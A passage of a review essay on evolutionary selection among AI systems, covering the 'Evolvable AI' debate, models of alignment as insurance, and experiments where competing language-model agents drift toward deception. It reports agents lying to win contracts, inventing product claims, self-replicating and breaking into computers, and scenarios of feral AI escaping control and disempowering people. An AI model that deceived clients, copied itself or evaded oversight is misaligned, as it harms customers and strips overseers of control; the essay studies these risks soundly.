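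Tierra, an experiment begun around 1990, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Short computer programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Some soon evolved into parasites, which used other programs' instructions to reproduce, although no one had designed them to do so and the programs had little or no intelligence.

An evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. The account also warns that any imperfect control on AI reproduction will favour systems that can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

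Müller and colleagues also worry about selective breeding itself. Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and these traits did not help either escape human control. But developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species.

Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one domain does not automatically produce a desire to dominate. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

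The two sides also disagree about how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. A main example in *Evolvable AI* is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of programming agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to produce a modified version, tests the result and may add it to the archive. This makes the agents better at modifying agents. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards open-ended evolution, whereas Boudry considers it ordinary breeding because humans chose the programming tests that determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about who sets the goal, but the system shows that people don't have to approve each generation.

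### The exchange of July 2026

In July the journal published a commentary by Boudry, which condensed the essay, and *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who argue that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

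In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers by again comparing developers to breeders who knew nothing about genes. The comparison fails because a breeder who misjudges a puppy has one dangerous dog, while a developer who misjudges a model may run millions of copies of it. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A model that performs ten million tasks a day would show that fault about 100 times a day.

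In their reply, Müller and colleagues challenge the idea of domestication most directly by citing experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. *What Does AI Want?* does not discuss these experiments, although Boudry and Friederich define domestication by control of reproduction. Still, to evolve in the wild, the copies would also need to keep finding computers to run on and to pass on differences that affected their survival.

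Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should act before the danger is certain, because the worst outcome could be the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that such precaution has often done harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel. But Boudry allows that a stricter rule may be justified when a catastrophe would be irreversible.

### What all sides accept

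All of these researchers believe that AI systems reproducing and competing outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks about where it could lead. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but expects some to escape eventually anyway, through accident or malice.

Boudry and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research disagree about how bad feral AI systems would be. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is limited comfort, since the Black Death still killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. The HUN-REN Centre warns that a system able to copy itself efficiently would eventually take resources that people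 need to survive.

It may be easier to settle how near the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators check whether an agent can create new copies of itself, whether the copies inherit its memories, tools or code, whether these can change, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether the agent has access to outside systems. Many commercial agents already keep memories, write their own tools and use the internet. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. Companies may be tempted to relax such a rule, because an agent that can rent more computers when it needs them will finish sooner than one that has to ask first.

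## When does selection favour alignment in models and experiments?

Both sides in the dispute over selfish AI agree that the outcome depends on which systems leave the most copies. Researchers can use mathematical models and small artificial markets to set the rules of selection and see which behaviour spreads. Under some rules, alignment can spread even when it puts a system at a disadvantage.

### Alignment as insurance

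*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes one way selection could favour alignment. Copies of a model share the same parameters, data centres and suppliers, so a single failure can hit a whole lineage at once. The lineage may then depend on people to restore it. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, helping people works like insurance, putting the lineage at some disadvantage in normal times but improving its chance of recovery after a disaster.

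In an invented example, 90% of generations are normal. In a normal generation, a selfish copy leaves 3 descendants, and an aligned copy, which spends some of its resources on people, leaves 2. In the other 10%, a shock occurs and people restore only the aligned copies. Aligned copies then leave 2 descendants each, while selfish copies leave an average of 0.1. Each lineage has a fixed aligned share, f, the fraction of its copies that behave in the aligned way.

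Selfish copies leave more descendants, an average of 2.71 per generation compared with 2. But growth compounds, so one bad generation shrinks the whole population built up so far. The table shows three lineages over nine normal generations and one shock, starting from a single copy.

| Aligned share | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
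| 0% | × 3 | × 0.1 | 1,968 |
| 25% | × 2.75 | × 0.575 | 5,172 |
| 100% | × 2 | × 2 | 1,024 |

The lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth eventually outnumbers all the others. Here that average is 0.9 ln(3 − f) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 1.9f), which is highest when f is about 25%.

The result depends on people telling the two kinds apart. If people restored both equally, aligned copies would make sacrifices for protection that selfish ones got anyway, and the best share of aligned copies would be zero. This holds even if aligned copies make people richer and better able to maintain AI systems, because selfish lineages benefit from that too.

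### How the advantage disappears

When people help only after shocks, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is above 1. Here p is the chance of a shock, and c is the fraction of its normal descendants that an aligned copy gives up. People help an aligned copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. After a shock, a copy leaves a descendants without help and h more with it.

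The first term is the value of the insurance. The second and third are deductions for help that reaches selfish copies by mistake and for the lineage's ability to recover by itself. In the example, the first term is 0.1 divided by a third, or 30%. The second is zero because people never help selfish copies by mistake, and the third subtracts about 5 percentage points because the lineage has a slight ability to recover alone.

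The conditions are harder to meet when shocks are rare. If shocks come in 2% of generations and alignment reduces a copy's number of descendants by 10%, the aligned share can't exceed 20%. It falls to zero if people direct their help correctly less than about 86% of the time, even if the copies can't recover by themselves. It also falls to zero, however accurate people are, once the copies' own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what human help provides.

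People may not be that accurate. GPT-4o, the model that users persuaded OpenAI to bring back, was known for its flattery.

AI systems could also come to need less help. An aligned copy in the example gives up one descendant in normal times to gain 1.9 after a shock. If spending the same resources on its own backups saved 2 descendants, selection would favour backups. Lo and Zhao show that the lineage would then abandon alignment altogether, because alignment would save fewer descendants for the same resources.

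Even without better backups, a growing AI population can outgrow the people who maintain it. If the total amount of human help in the example is fixed, selection stops favouring alignment once there are a little over six times as many copies, because the help available to each copy, measured in descendants, has then fallen from 1.9 to 0.3. That takes two normal generations. If the AI population could not keep growing without people, later shocks would shrink it and alignment might return. In this example it can, so alignment would eventually disappear for good.

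A more direct remedy is to reward aligned systems in normal times as well. If the expected extra reward for an aligned copy makes up for the disadvantage of being aligned, selection favours full alignment however rare the shocks are. Customers provide such a reward when they can recognise a well-behaved product and pay more for it.

Lo and Zhao examine another weakness of the insurance argument in an appendix. A lineage can be 25% aligned only if its copies behave independently. If they all act alike, the lineage must be wholly aligned or wholly selfish in any given generation. In the example, the wholly selfish lineage then wins, growing by a factor of about 2.14 per generation in the long run, compared with 2. Copies of a language model share their parameters and often behave alike, so this version may be closer to reality.

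### When people stop checking

Lo and Zhao model whether people would keep making the effort to tell aligned AI systems from selfish ones. Some people in the model check which systems deserve help, and others help indiscriminately. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, those who don't check get the same benefits without the effort. They therefore become more common until no one checks, and the alignment that depended on checking disappears.

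Checking can survive if the people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people already check. When too few do, AI systems gain nothing by being aligned, so there is no benefit to keep.

The model treats checking as a trait that parents pass to their children, so it would decline very slowly. Companies could stop checking much sooner by copying a competitor that saves money on tests. Public safety tests have the same underlying problem, because anyone can use Gray Swan's figures on cheating agents, whoever paid for them.

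### How much alignment do people need?

The share of aligned activity that is best for AI growth may be too small to sustain the human population. Suppose selfish activity harms people as much as the same amount of aligned activity helps them. Once AI's influence outweighs everything else, more than half of its activity must be aligned to keep the population from shrinking, but selection in the example above keeps only a quarter of it aligned.

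Lo and Zhao tested how often selection would maintain enough alignment by drawing 400,000 combinations of values for the main quantities in the model. Only 2.4% produced enough, even though they assumed that AI systems could never recover without people. Adding a reward in normal times, worth 20% of a copy's usual output, raised the figure to 36.4%. The ranges of values were illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that ordinary rewards would do much more for alignment than help after rare disasters would.

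Chance can also affect whether selection favours enough alignment. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could give AI systems more help, which made alignment more worthwhile. Two runs began identically but had different numbers of early shocks. In one, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI's growth, giving people time to multiply until selection favoured enough alignment. In the other, which had only one early shock, AI grew faster, its harm to people outpaced their growth, and the human population fell towards zero. Across 1,000 runs, people reached safety within ten human generations 52% of the time.

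People have some protection if AI systems depend on them completely. When the systems cannot recover from a shock without human help, a shrinking human population leaves the systems weaker after every failure. They then do less harm, and in the model they cannot drive people to extinction.

### Selection by alignment tests

For now, people can influence AI reproduction more directly by refusing to deploy systems that fail a test. This works only while they keep that control. Lo and Zhao consider what happens when controls end and people help all systems equally. If fully aligned systems reproduce 5% less than selfish ones in each AI generation, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of aligned to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value in that time.

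Tests also select for whatever earns a good score. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, by Jonathan Eicher, represents each AI model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has one number for its effect on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. A deceptive belief raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores are more likely to contribute to the next generation.

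About 35% of the surviving beliefs were deceptive when test scores had no correlation with real value, and none were when the correlation was perfect. In a version with three groups of beliefs, the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial pool, yet deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the increase, because the 32% includes every belief that scores well and does harm, even those from the other groups.

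Eicher then tried several remedies. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and slightly lowered the models' real value. Better evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the surviving models scored lower, which a developer competing on scores would dislike. Combining both remedies with mutation (random changes to the beliefs that models inherit) cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Mutation helped because it produced new and better models that could be selected with the improved tests.

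This simulation represents beliefs as random numbers and used no actual AI model. It supports a general point about selection by imperfect tests, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how common deception is in real systems.

### An arithmetic market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) also put real language models in competition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, running populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each round they had to do a calculation such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for any answer.

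Agents in both markets began with 1,000 units. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition with no money, two randomly chosen agents left each round and their replacements copied randomly chosen prompts.

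The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table shows the averages for the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The changes arose because prompts that made an agent unprofitable disappeared. The agents could not have been scheming to survive because, unlike the people who played the AI race game, they did not know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

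Selection may not explain all of the improvement seen when errors cost money. Accuracy rose by 57 points in that condition, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be chance, or the model may tend to add helpful instructions whenever it rewrites a prompt. In the Price equation, that tendency would count as transmission, not selection. Selection still had an effect, because final accuracy was significantly higher when errors cost money than in the neutral condition. When tokens cost money, selection more than reversed any tendency to improve.

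Accuracy fell in the token market even though nobody wanted wrong answers. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. A real customer would soon notice that nine sums in ten were wrong, but many customers pay by the token for work that is harder to check.

Where errors cost money, the surviving prompts included instructions to work through problems "step by step" and to "think out loud", but where tokens cost money, they called for "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". The same model therefore evolved towards readable reasoning in one market and away from it in the other. Nobody paid for readability itself in either market, so it was a by-product, as it was when chain of thought was first adopted.

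### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) retrained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the facts.

Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the writers on the versions that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the writers to predict the audience's comments, and usually persuaded more of the audience. The table shows the results of the second method. A separate model checked the texts for misleading content, which meant deceptive selling in the pitches and invented figures in the other two tasks.

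| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading texts before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model said the case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Qwen's social media posts had the largest increase in misleading content and the largest gain in approval. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for approval does not always require deception.

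Most of the changes were also small, and they depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by facts such as age, education and income. Deceptive selling increased again, as did populist language in campaign statements. On average, invented figures in those statements did not increase, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour on social media fell slightly.

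Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. Only 38 people made those choices, so the evidence is weaker than 925 independent judgements would be. They also judged only the descriptions and never received a product falsely described as silicone. Buyers who can return goods or leave bad reviews would create some pressure for accurate descriptions.

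A developer's rules can block this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models, the company's system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created a market in which lying was the easiest way to win. Two agents bid for a contract, and another language model, playing the client, chose between them based on what they said. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wanted a website within 14 days for no more than $5,000. Neither bidder could truthfully promise this, because one was within budget but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but charged at least $6,500.

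Ying and colleagues tested six models as agents that each reviewed a session and then rewrote their own instructions once. When the instructions did not mention deception, the models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. They also lied more often. GPT-5, for example, made false claims in 64% of its turns before the revision and 78% after it.

The six models had already lied in 84% to 94% of sessions before they revised anything, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that deception emerges when agents evolve under competition. One round of revision made the models more persuasive and somewhat more dishonest, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The early success rates are also puzzlingly low for a contest between two bidders. The client must often have rejected both, although it was told to pick a winner.

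Another group of agents was advised to win by being the best option and not to lie. These agents also won often, and Gemini won every contract in its ten scenarios. But the group still made false claims in around 40% of its turns. Its strategies also transferred less well than deceptive ones. When Ying and colleagues tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen won every time with a deceptive strategy and 67% of the time with an honesty-guided one. Honest strategies are harder to reuse because the bidder needs a real strength to advertise, and that differs from job to job. As long as nobody checks, a bidder can promise to meet every requirement in any job.

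In this market, the client never finds out that the website took 21 days, so the bidder keeps its fee and its reputation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may not capture how reputations develop over time.

Competition can also make agents more cooperative. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents decided how much to give one another, and the more successful half of each generation survived to advise newcomers. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and earned more, while those based on GPT-4o became less generous. The qualities a developer gives a model can therefore affect whether selection makes its agents more or less generous. But cooperation between agents isn't always good for customers. In another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite, two AI sellers learned to coordinate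 their prices.

### From toy markets to real ones

These experiments differ in how closely they resemble commercial practice. Businesses copy successful prompts and drop agents that lose money, so the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues partly reflects how companies set up agents. Changing a prompt is much quicker and cheaper than training a new model, and people can read the new prompt. An employer who finds an agent with the instruction "Silence is mandatory" can delete it. Changes to a model's parameters, like those El and Zou made, are much harder to spot. The bidding agents revised their own instructions, which is closer to learning from experience than to natural selection.

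The markets also leave out most of what made earlier technologies safer. They have no regulators, lawsuits or repeat customers, and no one chooses which agents to keep, a role Boudry thinks developers play. Only one of the markets penalised agents for mistakes, and its agents became very accurate. The results therefore show what unrestrained competition produces, but not how strong restraints would have to be to change the outcome.

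Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market that charges for both errors and tokens as a next step, and their figures allow a rough guess at the result. Agents that evolved in the market that charged for errors wrote 283 more tokens per answer than agents from the market that charged for tokens, and made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. If each token cost 1 unit and each error that customers caught brought a fine of 500, the first group would be more profitable only if customers caught at least two-thirds of the errors. If tokens cost a tenth as much, catching 7% would be enough.

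## Could AI systems that share human values compete in the long run?

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market competed for 25 rounds. Real AI systems may compete for decades, long enough for a small disadvantage to determine how wealth is distributed. If developers learn how to align AI systems but only some of them do so, the aligned systems might keep their share of the world's money and influence or gradually lose it.

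### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a reason to expect that people with aligned AI would keep their share of influence over the long-run future. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do too. For example, if an unaligned system can get rich by designing chips, so can an aligned one. The two differ only in how they eventually use the resources they gather. So if people and their aligned systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence.

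The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the first player could adopt any winning strategy the second player had. The second player therefore can't have one.

AI systems that share human values would lose ground to competitors that reinvest everything if they could not postpone spending on human welfare. Suppose two funds each start with $100 billion and earn 10% a year. One reinvests all its returns, while the other must spend a tenth of them on human welfare each year and so grows by 9%. After 50 years the first fund has $11.7 trillion and the second has $7.4 trillion, or 39% of their combined wealth. If the second fund had to spend half of its returns, its share would fall to 9%.

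If the second fund could postpone the spending, it would end up as large as its rival and have $11.7 trillion to spend on people. But people need to eat in the meantime, so a lot depends on whether the cost of looking after them grows with the fund. If it spends a fixed $1 billion a year, the fund has $10.6 trillion after 50 years, or 47% of the total, and its share hardly falls after that. Keeping people alive and comfortable is closer to a fixed cost than to a tenth of everything, so a fast-growing economy could easily afford it.

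### Where copying fails

Christiano lists many ways the assumption could be false. The most obvious is that alignment may be hard, in which case people cannot get an aligned system as capable as an unaligned one.

Aligned systems would still face disadvantages even if they were as easy to build and as capable as unaligned ones. An engineered disease could kill people while leaving a rival's computers running, so aligned systems have to devote resources to protecting people, which unaligned ones don't need to do. It may be easier to talk people out of their values than a machine out of its goals. A system indifferent to destruction can threaten a war that its opponents would give up a great deal to avoid, and a reckless system can take risks that a careful one would refuse. Most people also care about things besides the distant future, so they will spend money that a machine with long-term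 goals would invest.

Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, objected that an AI which defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes. If the best strategy is too subtle for the user to understand, the AI may never get permission to copy it. Christiano replied that the AI would serve the user's broad wish to gain influence that can later be put to any purpose, and would not have to follow the user's every hunch about how to gain it. This addresses the problem of users who are bad at business, but it less fully addresses the problem of users who choose the wrong system. Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time".

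Wei Dai also pointed out that the assumption is really a goal, since people would have to work to make it true.

### What if enjoyment does not pay?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later helped develop the 2013 race model, had described how a mind's own makeup could be a competitive handicap. His 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* imagines an economy of digital minds that can copy and edit themselves. In one scenario, they gradually hand over their thinking to specialised modules, much as a firm outsources its accounts. Each replacement makes a mind more productive, but in the end there may be nothing conscious left to enjoy the results.

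In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Music, jokes and dancing may have spread among our ancestors partly because they showed off health and wit to mates and allies. If employers can test a digital mind's abilities directly, it no longer needs such activities to demonstrate them, and time spent on them reduces the time it has for work.

Bostrom argues that evolution produced creatures capable of enjoyment because enjoyment happened to be advantageous, and that it may stop being so, though he doesn't predict whether it will. He proposes global coordination, perhaps through a democratic world government, which could use taxes and subsidies so that minds with lives worth living are not at a disadvantage.

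### Can goodness compete?

Carlsmith, also a philosopher, returned to the problem in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, where he separated several worries that people tend to conflate.

He thinks human workers will not be able to compete in the long run, because AI will do almost every job more efficiently. Human values might still compete. For example, when parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values, and an AI could do the guard's job.

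Carlsmith points out that an alignment tax can also come from the values themselves. Even if getting an AI to adopt good values took no extra resources, a system that refuses to lie or exploit anyone would have fewer strategies available than one that will do anything.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between races that all the competitors would like to end and conflicts in which one side doesn't want to stop. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to negotiate, even if it's hard. Negotiation doesn't work with what he calls "locusts", systems that value growth and consumption for their own sake. Even an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips would agree not to waste the raw material, but locusts have nothing to save it for. If burning up one galaxy got them to the next 1% faster, they would burn it, and everyone else might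 have to do the same or fall behind.

No company sells an AI system that cares only about gaining resources, although a trading agent told only to increase its capital comes fairly close. Carlsmith worries that competition would favour systems that come to value money or power for its own sake.

Whether locusts would win depends partly on the physics of space travel and warfare. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, in which case unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth. Carrying instructions for building a decent society may also slow a spacecraft very little. If they made it one part in a trillion slower, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Galaxies much further away than that are out of reach because the universe is expanding, so the gap would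 stay small. But the gap is this small only if the well-meaning travellers, like the patient fund, put off nearly all other uses of their resources until they arrive.

The alternative is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing. That might require worldwide limits on reproduction, weapons and new technology. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because an authority with such powers could become a tyranny or stagnate. He also thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious. Still, he tentatively thinks the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition.

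### When every system serves its owner

Competition between companies could be enough to make people lose their influence, even without locusts or the selfish systems that Hendrycks expects. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which this happens.

In the main story, software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can mine, build and manufacture without outside help. Goods become very cheap, so hardly anyone objects, and regulators can't keep up. By the time people understand that these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

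Critch then changes the details of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves to keep pace. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries must relax theirs or decline. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce remains. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Aligning or closing a single company might similarly make little difference.

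The gap in this story is that shareholders need to breathe, so software that really served them would not use up the oxygen. But owners might weaken that alignment themselves. Suppose a board reviews its AI manager's decisions every week, and a competitor drops its reviews and starts closing deals in minutes. The board may then tell its own manager to stop waiting for approval. The manager obeys, but from then on it makes more choices that the board would have rejected. All the boards might prefer to return to weekly reviews, but any board that did so alone would fall behind. This is a plausible way for owners to lose control of their companies, though much more would have to go wrong before people suffocated.

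In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the argument with more attention to institutions. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without people. Wages account for about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need police officers who will follow orders. Such dependence also protects people in Lo and Zhao's model.

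That protection weakens if AI does the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which therefore have less need to please their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, would have even less need to. Culture could change too, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

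Remedies in one area can cause problems in another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to depend on the state when it no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The comparison with oil states better supports relative disempowerment. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, though Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

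### Why interpretability would not be enough

Suppose a shipping company dismisses its last human planner because an AI system plans routes 3% more cheaply. Researchers who could read the system perfectly would confirm that it was honestly trying to save its owner money, and they would find the same at every other shipping company. Humans would lose influence through the combined effect of thousands of such decisions, even though no system had a hidden motive. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, society can drift away from human interests while each AI system does what it was told.

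Interpretability would still help with some of the other problems. It could help people avoid entrusting their money to a system with aims of its own, and help rival owners check that each was keeping a promise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still make sense of law and science by themselves. But a company or state that waited for people to understand everything would be slower than one that didn't, so the requirement would probably last only if it applied to all of them.

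### Law, ownership and bargaining

A law can remove a competitive disadvantage by applying the same requirement to everyone. If a government made both funds spend a tenth of their returns on human welfare, both would grow by 9% a year and neither would gain on the other. But a fund can move abroad. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which give up some of AI's economic benefits may fall behind those that don't, and that the more a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get round it.

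Income from ownership could replace wages. If the economy grew tenfold and people owned only a tenth of it, their share would be worth as much as everything the economy produces today. Most people own few shares, though, so somebody would have to distribute them, and courts would have to keep enforcing the owners' rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed rich for generations, which suggests that ownership is better at preserving people's comfort than their power.

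When every owner would prefer a slower race, the natural remedy is to bargain. Critch wants researchers to design ways for companies and countries to deal with each other that reduce the pressure to produce. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and be fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They regard limits on what AI systems may own or decide mostly as stopgaps.

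Competing is easier for aligned systems while they and people hold most of the world's resources. Suppose they start with 99% and spend a tenth of their returns on welfare, while unaligned systems reinvest everything. With returns of 10% a year, the unaligned systems would need about 500 years to catch up. If the aligned side spent half of its returns on welfare, they would need about 99 years. If AI raised returns to 100% a year, those periods would shrink to about 90 and 16 years. At any time before then, the aligned majority could use its greater resources to make unaligned systems spend the same share on welfare, if it noticed the trend and could agree on what to do.
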